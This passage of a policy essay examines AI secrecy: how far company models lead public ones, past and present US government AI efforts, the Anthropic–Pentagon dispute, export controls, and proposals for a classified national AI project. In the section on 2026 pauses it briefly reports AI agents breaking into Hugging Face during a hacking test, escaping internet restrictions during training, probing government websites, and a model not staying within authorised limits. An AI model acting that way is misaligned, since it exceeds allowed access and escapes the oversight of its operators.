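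The figures compare only models that outsiders can test. If closed companies hold back new capabilities for three to nine months, their best internal models could be 7 to 13 months ahead of the best public open-weight ones, including the four-month gap Epoch found between public models. Open-weight developers may have unreleased models too, so the real lead could be smaller.

A gap of this size means that secrecy delays the spread of an ability by months, at least for abilities that outsiders eventually match. It does not measure the loss of follow-on inventions that nobody made because the original method stayed secret. Researchers needed lists of the hidden inventions and genes to measure such losses from the wartime patent orders and Celera's licences, but no such list exists for AI companies' unpublished methods.

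### Security, profits and scrutiny

The argument for trade secrets is stronger for the latest training methods than for basic science. Defenders of secrecy usually point to the cost of research. The cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion by 2025, according to AI Frontiers. A company that gave its method away might not find investors for the next model. This argument is persuasive where copying is quick, but AI companies published a great deal before 2023 and still attracted money.

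They also worry about spies. A foreign government that copied a released model would still be months behind, but one that stole an unreleased model could catch up immediately. If that model could do AI research, the thief might pull ahead. Delaying release also gives people time to prepare. For example, security firms can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get anything similar.

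The companies' security, however, is far weaker than a nuclear programme's. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models. The first should stop amateur hackers, and the fifth should stop the most capable states. Google said its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second. At that level, secrecy may keep a method from university researchers and honest competitors but not from a determined government. Reaching the fifth level might require networks with no outside connection, which could slow the work, and it could also put off recruits used to an open culture.

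Critics care more about who checks the work. AI Futures Project expects that a company with AI as good as the best people at every mental task would keep it secret for months, while perhaps a few dozen people judged whether it was safe. The group proposes that companies publish what their internal models can do and why they think the models are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. It thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The figure is a guess, but outsiders would plausibly find mistakes that a small team had missed or preferred to ignore, much as Kantrowitz argued.

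The proposal would keep the weights secret, so it is compatible with some of the defenders' security concerns. The main disagreement is over whether publicity makes rivals work faster. The AI Futures Project essay explains that its author used to oppose openness because he thought it did. He now expects rivals to go as fast as they can anyway, and thinks the Chinese government would find out about an important secret project even if the American public did not.

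Secrecy also leads companies to duplicate work. If DeepSeek developed its method independently, it paid to discover something that OpenAI already knew. Companies presumably repeat each other's failed experiments too, since hardly anyone publishes failures, but no public data show how often. Some duplication is useful. Groves deliberately paid for several ways of making bomb material, and companies that cannot read each other's methods may find different solutions.

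Universities lose more from this secrecy than the companies do, because they have less compute and depend more on published work. As an example of what universities can contribute, Albergotti describes an idea for simpler computer processors that IBM developed in 1975 but set aside because it had no business use for it. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley heard about the idea and developed it with government money, and processors of this kind now run practically every smartphone. Language-model companies today are less likely to disclose the ideas they shelve.

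### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some companies slowed their own work for reasons largely unrelated to publication. That July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

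OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used outside tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

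The August pauses lasted weeks, too short to stand out in Epoch's trend, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because the companies chose to announce them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also limits how its methods spread, since competitors cannot query or distil an unreleased model.

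## Government AI, from building systems to buying them

The US government once tried to lead AI research itself. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a plan called Strategic Computing. Japan had started a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers the year before, and DARPA wanted to build them first. It planned to spend about $600 million over five years on machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Most of the work was unclassified and university researchers published their results, so the programme shows how well a government can direct AI research when secrecy doesn't hinder it.

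### A billion dollars for thinking machines

DARPA organised Strategic Computing in layers. The bottom layer was new chips and computers. The next was AI software for vision, speech, language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. The top layer was three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA meant the applications to give researchers specific goals, which work in the lower layers would make achievable.

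By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion without producing a thinking machine. In 1985 the vehicle drove itself about a kilometre along a road near Denver at walking pace. Later runs were faster, but shadows and changing light easily confused its cameras, and DARPA gave up on it before the end of the decade. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not enter service. The Navy had more success with planning software, which it used at its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.

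The programme looks more successful when judged by the inventions that followed from it. It paid for advances in speech recognition and in parallel computing, where many processors work on a problem at once. Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicle group later used a small neural network to steer a van, an early version of the approach that now dominates AI.

*Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts much of the blame on poor coordination. The projects shared the goal of machine intelligence, but nobody found a way to make the layers of technology fit together. If the vision software was late, the vehicle was late too. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that would impress the military and Congress, while Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, cared more about the underlying technology. Both had left by the end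 of 1985. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jacob Schwartz, decided that expert systems were shallow and sharply cut AI funding.

Better management would not have been enough, though, because the computers were far too slow. In June 1993 the fastest computer in the world was a Connection Machine at Los Alamos, made by a company that DARPA had supported. It ran at about 60 billion operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 required 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken this machine about ten million years.

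Companies that pursued the same ideas fared no better. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many expert-system firms failed soon afterwards. Japan also ended its own project in 1992 without the machines it had hoped for. Strategic Computing therefore shows that a government AI programme can miss its goals even when it is not secret, but it is poor evidence that government direction was the cause. Published physics had already made clear which questions the Manhattan Project had to answer, but in 1983 nobody knew which questions about AI were the right ones. A much larger budget would probably just have paid for more expert systems.

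### Who owns the computers now

The fastest computer of 1993 belonged to a government laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, April 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. Companies' share of the total computing performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The largest machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. The US government's largest, El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, had about 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

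The gap was also widening. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of the leading public ones by 1.9, so the ratio between them rose by about 40 percent a year. But the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing and would not include a machine that an agency had hidden, so the shares describe only known machines.

The government has since planned bigger machines. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it would build one at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and the software company Oracle, using 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Colossus already had twice as many chips, although each Blackwell chip is considerably more powerful.

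Government agencies find it harder to hire AI researchers than to buy chips. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That offer was extreme, but an experienced researcher at a frontier company can expect several times a federal salary even without competing offers. Unusual problems and a sense of duty attract some people to government work, but the background check can take many months.

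Most of the researchers at the top AI companies might not qualify for a security clearance. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, claims in *Under the Radar* that over half of them are foreign nationals, who can rarely get one. AFPI is warning about spies, but its claim also means that a classified programme could not simply hire the companies' staff. The Manhattan Project faced the same difficulty and largely ignored it. Enrico Fermi, for example, was still an Italian citizen when his reactor ran in Chicago.

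The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's main directive on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies, makes building AI the exception. Agencies should generally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum, issued in June 2026, also tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists and to set up a reserve of outside experts who can help when needed.

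### Nine billion dollars to catch up

An agency that buys a model also needs the hardware to run it. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the report as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In it, current and former officials said a chip shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires liquid cooling and a lot of electricity.

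The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years, when few people expected AI to need so much computing. For security, classified networks never connect to the public internet, so their data centres have to be physically separate, and a cloud company can't quickly convert an ordinary one. Amazon, which runs most of the agencies' classified AI, would need a long time to install the new chips even if the money arrived at once. Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion, and the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

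Four days after the report, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to congressional leaders asking for a standing supply of secure computing, which he compared to the national oil reserve. He described Los Alamos, where scientists had been able to run OpenAI's o3 model on an existing supercomputer, as an exception to general underinvestment. OpenAI had an interest in the request because it sells the models that would run on these computers, but his account of the shortage matches what the officials had said.

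The sums show how much the balance has changed. Nine billion dollars is $2 billion more than the hardware in Colossus cost. It is also about a ninth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary of international coverage in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

### Is there a better model in a basement somewhere?

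Many people believe that some government agency has a secret AI far ahead of anything companies have. Such secrecy has some precedent: the NSA and its partners knew things about ciphers years before outsiders did, and the CIA flew spy satellites under a false name. An agency with such an AI would deny having it, so denials are weak evidence, and the belief has to be tested against things that are hard to hide.

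The best of these is computing power. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4 was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. In 100 days, one chip would therefore do

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing the total by this gives about 145,000 chips. Colossus uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the run would need more than 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but a model ahead of the companies' own models in late 2026 would probably need more computation than Grok 4. Developing it would also involve failed experiments, which use more computing power.

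A government can hide what happens inside a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but it is harder to hide the building, its power lines, or the chip order, because the supplier's other customers are competing for the same chips. The Manhattan Project hid whole factories, but it had wartime censorship and there were no commercial satellites to photograph them.

Spending is weaker evidence. The American intelligence agencies asked for about $82 billion for their main programme in the 2026 financial year, and an official could probably hide a few billion dollars in it. But big secret purchases often become public. The public knew that Boeing's spy satellites were in trouble two years before the government cancelled them, and a newspaper reported the $9 billion request before it came to a vote.

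The agencies' behaviour as customers is more revealing. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August 2026 that "we want access to all the models", as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network or testing it against classified systems. Whichever he meant, an agency with much better models of its own would have less reason to want everyone else's. The NSA might still want them for comparison, or to learn what adversaries could buy, so the remark doesn't settle whether the agency has better ones.

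The chip shortage is harder to reconcile with a secret system. Training a frontier model takes a lot of chips, and the same chips can run one, so an agency with a hidden training cluster should be able to run the latest ChatGPT. Compartmentalisation could mean that the people who complained were not cleared to know about the cluster. But the White House approved the request, and Trump's memorandum gives agencies 120 days to improve their buying so that their staff no longer have to use weaker models than the public can. For the belief to be true, the president's staff would have to be either unaware of the secret system or willing to write a false premise into a directive and spend billions to support it.

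American agencies were early users of generative AI, but people outside government already had the technology. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that a contractor called Rhombus Power used it in 2019 to help agencies trace illegal fentanyl suppliers. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, that February. In 2024 thousands of analysts were using Osiris, an assistant developed by the CIA that ran on models from several commercial suppliers.

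An efficient algorithm would be easier to hide than a data centre. If a mathematician at the NSA had found a way to train a frontier model with a hundredth of the computing, evidence about power and chips would not reveal it. GCHQ needed only a few clever people to invent public-key encryption, but it had few rivals. Thousands of well-paid people are now looking for more efficient ways to train models, and they have the machines to test their ideas, so a secret lead, though possible, would probably be short.

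Even in cryptography, companies now report discoveries to the government. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. The companies evidently found something on their own that the agencies thought worth a public warning, though the NSA's mathematicians may already have known about the flaws and said nothing, as IBM's designers did with differential cryptanalysis.

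| Clue | What is publicly known | What would point to a secret frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | The known giant AI data centres belong to companies | A government site using hundreds of megawatts that its stated work doesn't explain |
| Chips | Agencies are short of the newest ones | Tens of thousands of advanced chips missing from suppliers' accounts of their sales |
| People | Agencies struggle to match company pay | Dozens of leading researchers leaving companies and going quiet |
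| Spending | $9 billion requested, mainly to run existing models | Budget leaks or audits that reveal a large training programme |
| Purchasing | Agencies want every commercial model | Agencies losing interest in new commercial models |
| Results | Companies report discoveries to the government | An agency showing an ability that no company's model has |

So an American agency is very unlikely to have independently built a general model better than the companies' best. There is less evidence about other governments, which publish less about their spending. But China had only about 15 percent of the known supercomputing in Pilz and colleagues' data, compared with 75 percent for the United States.

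Weaker versions of the belief are much more plausible. An agency may well be ahead on narrow tasks for which it has exclusive data. In late 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, asked for proposals for a new kind of generative model trained on its own images because, its innovation director said, existing models did not "understand the basics of geography". Agencies may also get commercial models with fewer restrictions, or get them before the public does. Such models would be better than those available to ordinary customers, but no better than those the developer itself has.

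### From commercial release to classified use

If the agencies mostly buy their models, their speed depends on how quickly new models reach people with clearances. That delay has fallen a lot. It corresponds to the third measure of speed, how long a result takes to spread.

Several of the dates come from interested parties. Microsoft, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced the first two moves themselves, and Lehane gives the date for Los Alamos. Axios' *Scoop* cites two unnamed sources for the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic thought too good at hacking to release to the public. The claim about Google's Gemini comes from an unnamed Pentagon official in another New York Times report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

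| Model | Available outside government | Government access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft offers it for top-secret networks, 7 May 2024 | Nearly 14 months, with accreditation still to come |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Palantir offers Claude on a secret-level network, November 2024 | Between 4 and 5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Runs on a Los Alamos supercomputer, August 2025 | About 4 months |
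| Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026, for selected organisations only | NSA reported to be using it by 19 April 2026 | At most 12 days after the announcement |
| A version of Gemini | 2026 | "Integrated" by the Pentagon, 2026 | 4 days, according to the official |

Microsoft could offer GPT-4 to users with top-secret clearance only after installing it in a purpose-built cloud with no internet connection. By then, the model was no longer much of an advantage. Eleven weeks later, Meta released Llama 3 405B, which matched GPT-4 and which anyone could download for free.

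The later delays are shorter partly because the secure cloud and the contracts already existed. The five rows also don't all measure the same stage of adoption, since a model can be offered without being used, or tested by a dozen people without an agency relying on it. The official did not say which version of Gemini the Pentagon had integrated, or whether it ran on a classified network. If the network was unclassified, the four-day delay is much less impressive. By comparison, GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 and reached federal customers in August through an approved but unclassified service, according to Defense One.

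The chip shortage also shows that an agency can get one model quickly and another slowly. In May 2026 the NSA could run Mythos, which worked on the previous generation of chips, but not the newest versions of ChatGPT. More chips alone would not have given the NSA access to those versions, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

In the best case, which is probably now real for some models and some users, a model reaches government users in a few days. The newest models more likely take months to reach the most secret networks. Most of that delay comes from security and purchasing rather than from any difficulty with AI, so it is one of the clearer examples of secrecy slowing something down. However, it slows the government's use of AI, not the companies' research.

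### The quarrel with Anthropic

A government that buys its AI also has to agree with the seller on how it may be used. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, replied that Raytheon does not tell the military where it may aim the missiles it buys. In March the government declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which allowed it to bar military contractors from using the company's products.

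Hegseth's comparison is reasonable up to a point, since voters choose the government and not Anthropic's managers. But a missile stays the same after delivery, while a model's maker trains its behaviour and may later update it, so the buyer depends on the maker for much longer. That dependence could strengthen the case of either the Pentagon, which feared being let down in a war, or Anthropic, which would remain responsible for what its product did.

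About a month after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Senior officials at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, argued that the agency needed the model to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. By May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorised the NSA to continue using Anthropic's model, and officials were completing a separate contract that kept Americans' data off limits. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic software from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait.

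The courts also disagreed, because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, which the judge had found to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

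Pentagon officials say that other companies' models have replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that used it. If so, the military lost little time because it had several sellers to choose from. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, no other seller had an obvious substitute, and the government made an exception for it. To prevent a repeat, Trump's memorandum directs agencies to buy from several suppliers and to write contracts that bar companies from switching off or altering systems the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

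If the government had built its own model, it would have avoided the argument over terms, but the model would have been worse. In 2026, officials who had to choose between ownership and a better model mostly wanted the better model, Mythos.

### Thirty days before anyone else

As agencies came to depend on commercial models, the government also began bringing the companies into its own system of secrecy. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government and the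 developer choose together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence for new models. The government may share test results with developers where appropriate. Still, a company can't fully prepare for a test it isn't allowed to see, and any employees who discuss the classified details will presumably need clearances. They would then know things about their own model that they could not tell some colleagues, so Quist's complaint about need-to-know rules would apply to commercial laboratories too.

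The memorandum followed three days later. In it Trump told the agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and securing data centres. He also called for high-security computing centres and for a classified annex within 90 days. Companies have good reason to accept this help because their own defences would probably not stop a determined state, but better protection tends to put more barriers between researchers.

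Officials finished the detailed framework for the tests by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had read it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Classifying the tests makes some sense, because a detailed test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking. It is harder to see what an enemy would learn from an unclassified description of the procedure.

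The government publishes some of its AI safety work, which lets anyone read and criticise it. In October the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises them.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Officials had learned that users could get round the safeguards, and they were worried about military and intelligence users in China and Russia.

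Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some of the engineers who had developed the models. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign. The department let selected partners back in on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after the public had been without it for eighteen days.

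Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because another arm of the government had cut them off. An agency with its own model would not have faced this risk.

For those eighteen days the controls worked rather like classification, except that they restricted people by nationality instead of by need to know, and applied to models that a private company had paid for and already released. If the controls had lasted, and if AFPI is right that over half of the leading companies' researchers are foreign, many of the people working on the next model could have lost access to the best tools. Eighteen days was probably too short for that to matter much. The controls also named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so staff could apparently still use a successor, and AFPI cites reports that one finished training in late June.

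AFPI is very concerned about that gap. It estimates that in early 2026 the companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones, less than the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months. If the world's best models are secret, companies hold them, and the government may not know what they can do. AFPI suggests extending the voluntary tests to these models, making companies provide access as soon as a model beats their previous best, or at least having them report its abilities regularly.

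Without a change of this kind, the rules give companies a reason to keep strong models to themselves. A model used only inside the company needs no 30-day preview and is unlikely to face an export ban, which a released model could face three days after launch. A company could also avoid the tests by releasing its model's weights, since the White House told developers in August that the tests would not cover open-weight models. But a frontier company is unlikely to give away a model that cost a billion dollars to train when holding it back for a few more months costs much less.

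## Proposals for a classified national AI project

By 2026 the American government was buying commercial models, testing them and occasionally restricting them, but companies still did the research. Some people want the government to go further and combine the country's best AI work in one national project under military secrecy. They usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which began with published physics and almost no commercial competition, but a national AI project would have to absorb or outpace companies that are advancing quickly.

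### What each proposal would hide

"IV. The Project" makes the most detailed proposal. It is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at every kind of mental work. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers. The companies and the government might instead form a joint venture, which would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Civilian uses would come later, as they did with nuclear power and jet airliners.

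Aschenbrenner wants to protect the model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that make a model better. In its chapter on security, Situational Awareness describes what this would take. Data centres, including those that only run finished models, would have no outside connection and be guarded like military bases. Researchers would need clearances and work under constant monitoring in rooms built to stop eavesdropping. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands across the industry can see the most important secrets.

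In Aschenbrenner's proposal, secrecy is meant to prevent theft, mainly by China. He does not claim that it would speed up research, and expects any gain in speed to come from pooling scientists, chips and money. He also wants elected officials, rather than company executives, to control a technology he compares to nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for their supplies, which would oblige manufacturers to fill those orders first. The recommendation did not mention classification, so a programme on these terms could leave the companies' research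 as open or as closed as it is now.

Later proposals are looser or narrower. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), but that was more a slogan than a plan. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note sceptical of centralisation, outlines a project that would do only the initial training and safety testing. Several private companies would then adapt its models and sell access to them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider leaving the research where it is and letting government agencies classify dangerous findings.

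| Proposal | Who would do the research | What would be secret |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Merged laboratories in a joint venture with the government | Weights, methods and most of the daily work |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Companies with long-term government contracts | Not specified |
| Forethought's narrower design | One project for initial training and safety tests, companies for the rest | Not specified, but companies would get models close to the frontier |
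| Mark and Scher | Companies and universities, as now | Findings that an agency classifies |

### Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission, which American officials have compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, is neither secret nor an attempt to build AGI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect AI, supercomputers and the Energy Department's national laboratories, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that in July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4.

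Technology companies have promised Genesis money and computing, and the White House puts the federal commitment at more than $5 billion. That is less than the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. The programme gives scientists AI to use and leaves building frontier models to others.

The Trump administration set up two AI bodies in autumn 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates AI policy across the government. It has 120 days to report on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties and the cost of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney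 general, Todd Blanche, as saying that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators".

By December 2026, the United States had not publicly begun a classified project to build frontier AI, and no other government was publicly known to have one. China's best-known models come from companies, several of which publish their weights. A secret project would not appear in the news, but American agencies' shortage of chips is evidence against one in the United States. Aschenbrenner's forecast of such a project runs to 2028 and could still come true, though the administration would have to reverse its recently stated position that development should be left to companies.

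### How much computing a government could gather

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a national project could add. They assume that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of the economy as the United States spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of the country's economic output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

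Their first calculation uses the Apollo figure for three years. One dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent of the money buys hardware and that a dollar buys 30 percent more performance each year. They also assume that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed and that less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, could then use

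0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and about two years earlier than the normal trend would reach it.

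The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power stations usually take around five years to build, but a government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first and requisition electricity from existing plants, which no company can do. The power industry already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho expect chips to run short before power does. A government might not build the data centres any faster than a company would. xAI built Colossus in just over four months, when even sixteen would normally be considered very impressive.

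Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan might trigger a national project but would also cut the supply of chips. Purchases on that scale would also raise prices, and enormous training runs need a series of smaller tests, which take time regardless of funding. Their timeline is also out of date, because it assumed three years of heavy spending and no such project had started by the end of 2026.

Even without extra money, merging the country's computing would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, which Berg and Ho think is worth about a year of progress. But the government would have to take more than the AI laboratories' share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Much of the rest serves other companies' customers, and taking it over would cut the income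 that pays for new chips.

None of these gains requires secrecy, and Berg and Ho deliberately leave open whether the project would be secret. A public consortium with the same money and legal powers could get the same chips.

A merged project might also improve communication between researchers. Those at OpenAI and Google can't compare unpublished results today, but in one laboratory they could, as the physicists at Los Alamos did. A secret project could therefore be more open internally than the present industry, depending on how strictly it applied need-to-know rules.

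### What could slow the project down

Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic than several companies and to try fewer new ideas. China might also respond by speeding up its own work or by trying to slow the Americans, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. The note gives no numbers and concludes that the net effect on speed is unclear. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but mainly because of the power it would give a small group of people.

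The loss of independent attempts worries me less as a matter of headcount than of who can say no.

 

If one company rejects a good idea, its inventor can take it to another company or start one. In a single project, the inventor may have nowhere else to take an idea that the director rejects. The director could choose to fund several approaches at once, as Groves did, but competition among companies produces rival attempts without anyone planning them.

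Security clearance rules would shrink the team because many of the companies' researchers are foreign. Aschenbrenner proposes including Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. That would make it easier for a British researcher at Google DeepMind to join, but not for a Chinese researcher in California, who might then take a job with a rival.

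The people who remained would have to work under rules that few AI researchers have experienced. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels of protection for research ideas, to go with RAND's earlier levels for model weights. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because someone can give one away in a short conversation.

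| Level | Meant to stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professional hackers | Encryption, staff training, sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places |
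| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

The first two levels impose little burden, the third begins to hinder work, and the last two would probably change how the whole organisation works. The ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Los Alamos got its exception from compartmentalisation for much the same reason.

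Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not quantify the lost productivity. The specialists they consulted mostly agreed that strict security was expensive but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Only one of the twenty workshop participants had a background in AI research, so the group probably knew more about espionage than about training models.

Good estimates are scarce elsewhere too. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University asked whether even the much milder security rules at American universities might be slowing the country's success. For classified work, there is Szilard's guess of an eighteen-month delay, which looks too high, and an estimate repeated by Quist that security can account for up to half of a project's cost.

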